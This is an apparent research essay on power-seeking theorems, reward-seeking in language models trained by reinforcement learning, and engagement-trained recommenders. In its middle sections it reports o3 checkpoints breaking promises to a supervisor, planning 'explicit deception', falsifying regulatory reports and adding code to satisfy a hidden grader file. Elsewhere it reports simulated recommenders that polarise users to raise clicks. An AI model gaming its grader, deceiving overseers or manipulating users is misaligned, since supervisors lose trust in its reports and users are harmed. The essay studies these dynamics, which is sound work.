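Here $V_R^*$ is the most reward an agent can collect starting from $s$, $\gamma$ is the weight it gives to the future, and the average is over many possible reward functions $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front of the average keeps the total finite. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at a range of goals.

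The theorem applies when an agent chooses between two branches, and the larger branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the smaller one, with the states relabelled, plus some further options. Any reward function's numbers can be reassigned to different states. For each reassignment that makes the smaller branch strictly better, swapping the matching states produces a corresponding one that makes the larger branch strictly better, so at least as many reassignments favour the larger branch as the smaller one. This is what the paper means by "most reward functions". Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, being caught leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions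 therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

A smaller case gives an actual probability. A coding agent that keeps its reviewer's approval can merge its change, rewrite the module or move on to another task. If it loses approval, it can only stop. Suppose the rewards for these four outcomes come independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require approval, so

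$$P(\text{keeping approval is best}) = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Counting the ways to reassign the rewards gives the same answer. Four different rewards can go to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to one of the three outcomes that require approval. If $n$ outcomes require approval instead of three, and one still does not, the probability is $n/(n+1)$.

The calculation shows that approval is useful to an agent, but it doesn't show how the agent would get it. An agent could also keep a reviewer's approval by working carefully, and nobody would object to that. To support the troublesome version of the claim, one would also have to show that flattery or evasion sometimes works better than careful work.

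### What the critics dispute

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* does not dispute this kind of arithmetic. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices those desires would favour. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. A bias appears when one act leads to further choices. In Gallow's example, the agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes in all, today's is the best only one time in four, as in the reviewer case. Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards survival or gathering resources as such.

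These biases can conflict. Plans that keep many choices open are more numerous, but they also tend to leave more to chance, and in a discussion of an earlier draft Gallow wrote, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out". A bias toward keeping choices open can also favor danger. Suppose the safe option ends the game, while surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice. A randomly motivated agent is then more likely to play than to take the safe option. A coding agent might similarly risk its reviewer's approval to have more options later.

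Gallow's more practical objection is that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to get it, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Costs can be added to the reviewer case. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and keeping approval costs $c$, the probability that it is still worthwhile is

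$$\tfrac{3}{4} - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4}.$$

At $c = 0.25$ this is almost exactly one half, so a $c$ equal to a quarter of the reward range removes the whole bias.

Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which measures power by the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Permission seems to meet the first, weaker condition, because an agent with permission to merge a change can still decide to stop. If the agent in the reviewer case could also stop, keeping approval would be strictly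 better three times in four and no worse otherwise, as long as it required no sacrifice.

But real options usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Neither position is more powerful until we know something about the agent's goals. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether an agent has more influence over a reviewer when it can get one result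 blocked or when it can get one result favoured.

Tarsney adds that the results predict more about agents with a real chance at near-absolute power, and relatively little about agents in a world of many competing actors. Power in Tarsney's sense need not be scarce. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Approval can also be given to one party without leaving less for the others, but attention can't.

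Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often conflated: that something would help achieve many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but that doesn't mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad thinks the theorem about optimal policies does not establish the third claim. Turner and colleagues themselves only conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

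Thorstad also objects to using the number of states to predict what an agent will do. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep. With enough states in the network, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. That conclusion, if right, offers an easy solution to the problem of agents resisting shutdown. But if it seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states was never good evidence about what an agent would do. The reviewer case has the same weakness. If we divide "stop" into ten ways of stopping, each with its own independent reward, keeping approval is best only 3 times in 13.

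Thorstad also objects that reassigning rewards reveals little about a particular agent, which acts on the rewards it has. A person who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided reversed values that favor robbing her, since an ordinary upbringing was never likely to produce them. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards, which the count ignores. But they add that rewards without bad incentives may still be hard to find.

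### When the training signal is known

All these arguments are about predicting the behavior of agents whose goals we don't know. The designers of a recommender know that they trained it on watch time, and the claim about attention follows from that fact, so it doesn't depend on convergence. Gallow's point about random desires and Thorstad's complaint about reassigned rewards therefore don't affect it. Tarsney's result doesn't either, because watch time scores every option, so there is no need to rank the options by power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a training signal, promoting the goal can simply mean raising the expected score.

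The claim also doesn't require a catastrophe. Turner's thesis imagines thousands of narrow systems competing for people's attention as intensely as Facebook does, until humanity has effectively lost control of its future. Turner calls the scenario implausibly specific, and showing that it would end in a loss of control would take much more argument. But the competition for attention requires only that firms train systems on engagement.

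When the training signal comes from unit tests or proof checkers, knowing this strengthens the critics' case. An agent that proves theorems in a sealed environment has no reviewer to please, so it doesn't matter that most reassignments of its rewards would favour pleasing one in some other environment. A coding agent that needs a user's permission is an intermediate case. Its designers can trace the route to reward that runs through the user, but whether that route matters depends on numbers like those in the package example, which they can't get by counting outcomes.

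Gallow's point about costs applies to every signal, but more to some kinds of influence than others. A compliment takes a few words, so an assistant whose raters like compliments has little reason to withhold them. Shaping what a reviewer notices over a week of work takes planning and may fail, and doing the work properly may be easier. Thorstad's bank example also applies, because a signal can reward flattery while other parts of the same model's training teach honesty. What a signal rewards is therefore only partial evidence of what the model will do.

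We can know a model's training signal, though, without knowing what goal it learned. A model rewarded for passing tests might come to pursue something that tended to accompany passing, and the convergence arguments would then regain some of their force. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) gives a version of these arguments that doesn't depend on random goals. If an agent has a settled goal that takes time to achieve, shutting it down early leaves less of the goal achieved, whatever the goal is. The agent therefore has some reason to make people less likely to intervene, and winning their approval is one way to do so. Clark concedes that this establishes an incentive and not a prediction, because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

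## Whether varied training teaches models to pursue the grader's approval

A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests might learn to write good code, or it might learn to work out what the grader checks and supply that. As long as the tests are good, both earn the same reward. The second is called *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

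If training on many different tasks favours reward-seeking, a model that learned to satisfy automated graders, such as proof checkers and test suites, might also seek a person's approval when that person scores its work.

### A skill that pays on every task

Suppose a training run has 1,000 episodes, each a scored attempt at a task, and a model needs 100 episodes to learn the particular skill each task requires. With five tasks, each gets 200 episodes, and the model has learned all five skills by the halfway point. With 50 tasks, each gets 20 episodes, and the model learns none of the skills.

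Now suppose the model could instead learn a general skill, inferring what the grader rewards from its instructions and files. This takes 600 episodes, but episodes from any task count towards it. With five tasks, the local skills take only 500 episodes in total, so the model learns them first. With 50 tasks, they would take 5,000, while the general skill would still take 600, so the model can learn it within the run.

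These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how well the general skill transfers. If an episode on one task counted half as much on the others, each of the 50 tasks would get the equivalent of $20 + 0.5 \times 980 = 510$ episodes of practice. The model would then not learn the general skill in time either.

Other strategies, such as reading instructions carefully or trying to do what the user meant, also earn reward on every task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over them. Reward-seeking gains an advantage if some graders reward things the developers didn't intend, or if a grader's standard is easier to guess than a person's intention. For example, if the graders for five of the 50 tasks accept a shortcut that users would reject, a reward-seeking model can take the shortcut on those five and do honest work on the other 45.

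Developers usually add variety to training to remove a bad habit. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. Moving the coin around would expose that habit, because running right would no longer reliably reach the coin. But changing the task does not lower the score of a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards, so variety that removes narrower habits can leave reward-seeking in place.

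### A toy model of competing strategies

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, turns the selection argument into a mathematical model of reinforcement learning (RL). It sorts attempts at a task into two kinds, depending on whether the AI model being trained reasons about reward before acting. Whichever kind scores better becomes more common, and the AI model gets better at the kind it practises more.

Three quantities determine whether training favors reward-seeking or direct attempts. The *skill gap* is how much better reward-seeking attempts score than direct ones at a given moment. *Learnability* is how quickly each kind improves with practice. *Transfer* is how much practice in one environment (a task and its grader) carries over to another.

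In a single environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with more skill than the direct approach, which catches up too slowly, or it can start level and improve fast enough to pull ahead. In either case, it loses if direct skill improves fast enough. Adding environments that all resemble one another equally keeps the equations in the same form but raises the effective learning rates. If reward-seeking skill transfers much better than direct skill, adding environments therefore works like making reward-seeking easier to learn.

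The *critical diversity* is the number of environments at which reward-seeking comes to dominate. It is higher when the untrained model rarely reasons about reward, because training has little reward-seeking to reinforce. The modeled relation between the two is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. As a hypothetical example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start required three times as many environments, making it a hundred times rarer would require nine times as many. A model that almost never thinks about its grader could therefore still become a reward-seeker if its training were varied enough.

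The author also simulated environments that differed from one another and found the same pattern, but only by assuming that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than direct skills. Most of the conclusion follows from those assumptions. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't improve the reward-seeking approach to it. The author calls this probably unrealistic, since an agent that learns to debug can use that skill for either purpose. The model adds up transfers linearly and treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that an attempt either has or lacks. It also leaves out any penalty for learning and using each skill, which a reader of the post asked for. The author notes that a penalty on long reasoning could reduce the advantage of reward-seeking.

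Evidence from real training supports the general idea that training selects among strategies, but it also suggests how reward-seeking could fail to become a model's general strategy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares solutions to the same problems by Qwen, a family of open models, before and after RL, and finds that training changed how often the models used strategies they already had. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that choosing among existing strategies can matter more than getting better at them, and that RL can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems. Such a model can keep a separate approach for each kind of task instead of relying on a general one such as reward-seeking.

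The benefits of variety may also level off. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on one collection of tasks after another kept improving when diversity was intermediate but stalled when it was high. Changing the architecture didn't help.

### Traits that rise along with reward

A trait can become more common during training even if the reward ignores it. Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares RL to this kind of breeding and shows that an equation George Price published for evolutionary biology in 1970 also describes how traits spread or disappear during training.

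Let $s$ measure how much of a trait an output has, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new average of the trait is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, with the average taken over the old outputs. Because the new probabilities must still add up to one, $\mathbb{E}[\omega] = 1$, and the change in the average is

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

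The trait therefore spreads if the outputs that have it tend to become more likely. The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes as the model changes, such as a pattern in its internal activations. That term is zero for a trait measured from the text alone.

When an output either has the trait or lacks it, and a share $p$ of outputs have it, the covariance becomes

$$p(1-p)(\omega_1 - \omega_0),$$

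where $\omega_1$ and $\omega_0$ are the average values of $\omega$ for outputs with and without the trait. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and one training step makes those attempts 1.2 times as likely on average. The others fall to about 0.98 times their old probability, and the share with the trait rises from 10% to 12%. If $p$ is zero, nothing happens however well the trait would have paid. A similar dependence on the starting point appears in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, where the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it tries at first.

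Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, then measured how much the model's answers shifted when they changed a wrong suggestion.

When suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, the effect was close to zero. When they had been right at least half the time, some models followed almost every wrong suggestion (one of three runs at 50%, and two of three at both 75% and 90%). Following a suggestion that is right half the time is a poor strategy in the long run, since a comparison model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. But the example question has four options, so a model that can't yet do the arithmetic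 would get only a quarter of such questions right by guessing. The suggestion gives the model a head start, much like the skill gap in *Physics of RL*, and can evidently stop it from learning a better strategy.

Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes, differing by less than 0.016 at the end of training. In a second experiment, which tracked 15 internal features of a larger Qwen model, predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98. The equation is true of any change in probabilities, so this agreement mainly confirms that one can estimate its terms from samples. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast new ones. They also didn't test reward-seeking, since a model can follow a suggested answer without any idea that a grader exists.

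*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The authors report verifying it across RL pipelines. They argue that such measurements give researchers common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate discussion of how traits spread. Researchers could use measurements of this kind to test the claim that varied training favours reward-seeking.

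### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

To find out whether a real model seeks reward, researchers need cases where what the grader rewards differs from what people want. Telling the model in a prompt that the two differ doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model chose to follow users' wishes on the grounds that graders would reward that.

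They instead changed what the model believed by training it further on invented documents. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of blog posts, memos and articles that described OpenAI's automated code grader as preferring single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership as preferring double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described AI models complying with either preference, because the copies might then have imitated those models.

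If the first copy uses single quotation marks more than the second, it is siding with the grader. For a coding style $f$, a grader $G$ and a rival authority $D$, the basic measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is the share of programs that use $f$ and $\neg f$ is the opposite style. The rival is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. For most comparisons they convert each share to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, so that a style the model already uses nearly all the time can still register a change.

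They checked the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It usually identified whom each version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader.

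They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of those other three conflicted with each other, the model's preference changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were merely better at learning from documents of any kind. However, the growth was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

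Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The researchers measured how often each copy broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Earlier checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
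| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as failures, reasoned that its grader would run unit tests, and planned what it called "explicit deception". The pattern was similar in a second test, where an agent could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

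The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing didn't create the behaviour. The other copy changed more. It nearly stopped breaking promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. The authors suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest in general. The difference between the copies is therefore better evidence of reward-seeking than either rate alone.

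Training a model to cheat had an even larger effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Learning to cheat on tests seems to make a model more responsive to beliefs about graders in general, but the size of the effect varies widely between models.

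None of these comparisons isolates the effect of variety. The o3 checkpoints come from different stages of one run, so they show reward-seeking growing with more training, and nobody trained a matching model for as long on fewer kinds of task. The growth may also depend on how a particular developer trains. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. This counts against treating reward-seeking as an automatic product of this kind of training, though a failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

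### Whether a model has to represent reward

Turner raised a more basic objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Training uses reward to strengthen whatever led to an action, but the trained model needn't want reward or even have a concept of it. An agent rewarded after rerunning its tests becomes more likely to rerun them, and it can acquire that habit without thinking about why.

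The objection is right that training does not require a model to represent its grader. *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case of a model that memorises a table of good actions for every environment. The arithmetic models that followed suggested answers are a real example, since reward could shape that habit without the models representing the grader. Højmark and colleagues also accept this point, and they define a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on that representation.

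Their experiment tests whether a particular model does so. The documents changed what each copy believed about the grader, but the copies received no reward for following the preferences described. A model acting only on fixed habits would have had no reason to change its quotation marks or keep a promise it would otherwise have broken. The difference between the two copies therefore shows that some of the late checkpoint's behaviour depended on its representation of the grader. Turner's essay explains why nobody should assume such dependence in advance, but the o3 results show that it can occur.

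Evidence from models' internal representations supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from hard-to-exploit ones, and that this distinction grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so that representation had played a part in earning reward.

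A model can also reason about its training without trying to maximize reward. Højmark and Newman (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a misaligned action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. In their examples, the model takes this into account when deciding how to act, apparently to protect goals that it thinks match its developers' intentions. The experiment with opposite beliefs can't distinguish a model like this from one that wants a high score for its own sake, because either may do what the grader rewards while the grader is watching.

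### Why an automated grader is not a person

In the o3 experiment, the grader was a program, and satisfying it conflicted with what people wanted. When the late checkpoint broke its promise to finish the task, it did what it believed the program rewarded, against the wishes of OpenAI's leadership and to the detriment of a supervisor. Schoen, a co-author of the study, writes that the grader models reason about is not a person who shows approval or disapproval, and doesn't seem to be another human authority either. In coding environments, models may search for a literal grading script. One o3 checkpoint added unrelated code to its answer because a hidden file in its workspace checked for it.

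If training had taught o3 to pursue approval from anyone who might give it, users should also have gained influence. Comparing users with the fictional European law is a fair check, since the authors included the law as an authority that a coding model has little reason to care about. The model's preference between the two changed comparatively little over the run. The results are therefore evidence that o3 became more sensitive to an automated grader, not that it increasingly wanted to please people.

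Seeking the grader's approval could still amount to seeking a person's approval where that person's reaction is the score. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader, and a coding agent might treat a human reviewer as one too if it had reason to think that clicks on "approve" affected its reward. The o3 experiment didn't test whether a habit learned from test suites would carry over to that reviewer. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding environments they studied. They also expect that a chat model trained on human preferences may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, where a coding model may be less aware of it.

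An agent that seeks reward can use up people's time even if it never seeks their approval. If it breaks its promises not to use a tool 87% of the time, its supervisor can't rely on those promises and has to check the record of its actions to see whether it used the tool.

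## Attention in recommender systems trained on engagement

A recommender gets its score from what people click, watch and share, whereas o3's grader was a program. It may hold people's attention by giving them what they value, but it can also get a high score without doing so.

### From a click to the next feed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe the recommender system of one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform logs what each user watches, likes and shares, and condenses those habits into a list of numbers. When the user opens the app, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. For each candidate, it predicts several reactions, such as how long the user would watch and whether they would share it, and combines the predictions into one score. It then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring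 videos to the user's phone. What the user does with them becomes new training data, which changes the next predictions. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches 120 of them for at least five seconds and spends 1.8 hours in the app.

In a simple version, the score of a post $x$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x),$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the predicted chance that the user takes action $k$, and $w_k$ is how much the platform values that action. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

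The weights can matter as much as the predictions. The following numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of a reply | Chance of a like | Score if a reply counts 10 and a like 1 | Score if each counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political insult | 10% | 5% | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Bicycle repair tip | 2% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The insult ranks above the repair tip whenever a reply counts for more than about 1.9 likes. Because space in the feed and the user's time are limited, the insult then takes attention that the repair tip would have received. The user's tastes are the same under both sets of weights. As Luo and colleagues note, the platform's business goals determine the weights.

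The loop can also miss what people like. If the system wrongly predicts that somebody dislikes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so it collects little evidence of its mistake. Luo and colleagues call this an "inaction zone", in which ordinary use produces too weak a signal to change what the system recommends.

### Tastes, impulses and changed tastes

A recommender system can increase viewing time by serving a user's taste, exploiting an impulse or changing the taste, and a log of viewing time doesn't show which happened. Suppose a cyclist starts to spend more time on a video app. The app may have found repair videos that the cyclist would gladly have searched for. It may have found crash compilations that the cyclist watches at one in the morning and regrets the next day. Or, after months of crash compilations, the cyclist may have come to prefer them to repair videos, and the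 app has an endless supply of them.

One way to detect impulses is to ask people what they want to see. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, partly on whether they wanted to see tweets like these on Twitter.

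The engagement-ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. They also made readers feel worse about the other side. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety after seeing the ranked feed. The researchers had expected more happiness but less anger, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back.

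Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than those in a chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had already found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The ranker therefore seems to have matched users' existing tastes a little better than a chronological feed did, while the political tweets it selected held people's attention even though they said they didn't want them.

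Survey answers measure regret only indirectly, however, and some people may not like to admit that they enjoy a political fight. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to rate tweets they might normally have scrolled past. The audit covers a single moment for each user, so it can't show whether the feed changed anyone's tastes.

### Making people easier to satisfy

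A recommender could gain from changing users' tastes if some tastes are easier to serve than others. Suppose a system is scored on how often it correctly predicts a user's next click. If a user clicks on sport and politics equally often, the system's accuracy is limited to 50%. If the feed shifts that user towards choosing politics nine times in ten, accuracy can rise to 90% even though the system is no better at modelling people.

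*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how an algorithm can improve its score by changing the distribution of its own inputs, which for a recommender are its users and their interests. The paper calls such a change *auto-induced distributional shift*. The shift can be harmless or even desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts. An incentive to cause the shift is called "hidden" if training doesn't lead the system to act on it. A designer can try to hide the incentive by training the system only on immediate results.

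Their experiments show that this precaution can fail. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to its current reward but subtracts one point from the next. Cooperating is therefore like showing a user a less appealing post now to make later posts more successful. An agent trained only on its current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

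Krueger and colleagues then added an outer training loop. They trained many copies of the agent side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had cooperated earlier were by then getting the benefit, so they tended to survive, and with large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without an outer loop.

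A similar effect appeared in a simulation of a toy news recommender, where showing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and how often users visit depends on how well the top article suits them. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same accuracy, systems with the outer loop caused more change than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

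Real companies have something similar to an outer loop. Milli and colleagues note that platforms test rankers against one another to find those that keep users coming back. If a company tries ten rankers trained only to predict the next click and keeps the one whose users return most often, it may select one that happens to build habits in its users.

Recommenders trained directly on long-term engagement have a clearer incentive to change people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the incentive diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to define *user tampering*. User tampering is possible when a recommender can increase its reward by influencing a user's preferences. A recommender exploits this possibility if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend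 if recommendations couldn't change preferences.

In one simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Based on some research on real social media users, the simulation assumes that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

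The trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics. During the second quarter, it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, although few clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, articles they already liked.

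This can increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the chance of a left-wing click from 40% to 75%. Showing them would lose $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$ clicks, but the 15 left-wing articles that followed would add $15 \times 0.35 = 5.25$.

The tampering policy's advantage may not be large. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple policy that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful one. It got a similar number of clicks, even though it polarised users only by accident. They consider this a reason for more concern, because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though a safer one was nearly as good.

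Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a recommender's success depends on changing its users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as another list $x_t$, and modeled engagement as their dot product $u_t^{\top}x_t$. This lets them score the same items using both the preferences a user has developed and the preferences the user started with.

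One simulation study compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained on long-term engagement. The simulated users all begin with similar tastes and drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain other tastes choose more consistently by design, so a recommender can engage them more easily.

| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-term engagement |
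|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term system did 31% better on the usual measure, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. Both systems shifted users' tastes, though the one trained on immediate engagement shifted them less.

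The bottom row of the table is meant to account for how people change on their own. A cyclist who takes up gardening doesn't want videos scored by last year's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same problem for any system that scores recommendations against a fixed model of the user. Random recommendations are a crude stand-in for life without a recommender, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, but this kind of comparison needs some baseline.

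All three studies used simulated users and built in the effect of recommendations on the users' behaviour. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which the long-term system would act on its incentive. The results are good evidence that common training methods can find and use such an effect when it is strong and simple, but the studies didn't measure how easily a feed can change real people.

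### Experiments on real feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. The paper reports that users who made this switch were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

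Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) partly explains why. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. This also complicates the Twitter audit, since a chronological feed includes accounts that users found through the algorithm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out this long-term influence.

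The one-way effect may help explain why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. Scimex notes that those studies couldn't determine whether previous exposure had already shaped people's views. The platforms also differ. Nature Asia reports that X's algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

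The X experiment shows that a deployed recommender changed what people thought, but it doesn't show user tampering. Tampering requires that the ranker chose posts it wouldn't have chosen if users' opinions were fixed. The results don't indicate that conservative users were easier to engage, or that the change in users' opinions caused the rise in engagement. The ranker may simply have promoted posts that got reactions, with the political shift as a side effect.

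Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence of a recommender learning from a change in its own feed. In the spring of 2022, a Chinese platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the system added a constant to the score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once a user received one reminder, so it directly changed at most about one in 400 of a typical user's daily recommendations.

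The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treated group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. For someone who normally spends 1.8 hours a day on it, 2.18% is a little over two minutes a day. After the platform removed the boost, total use stayed up by about 1% for six weeks before the difference disappeared, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

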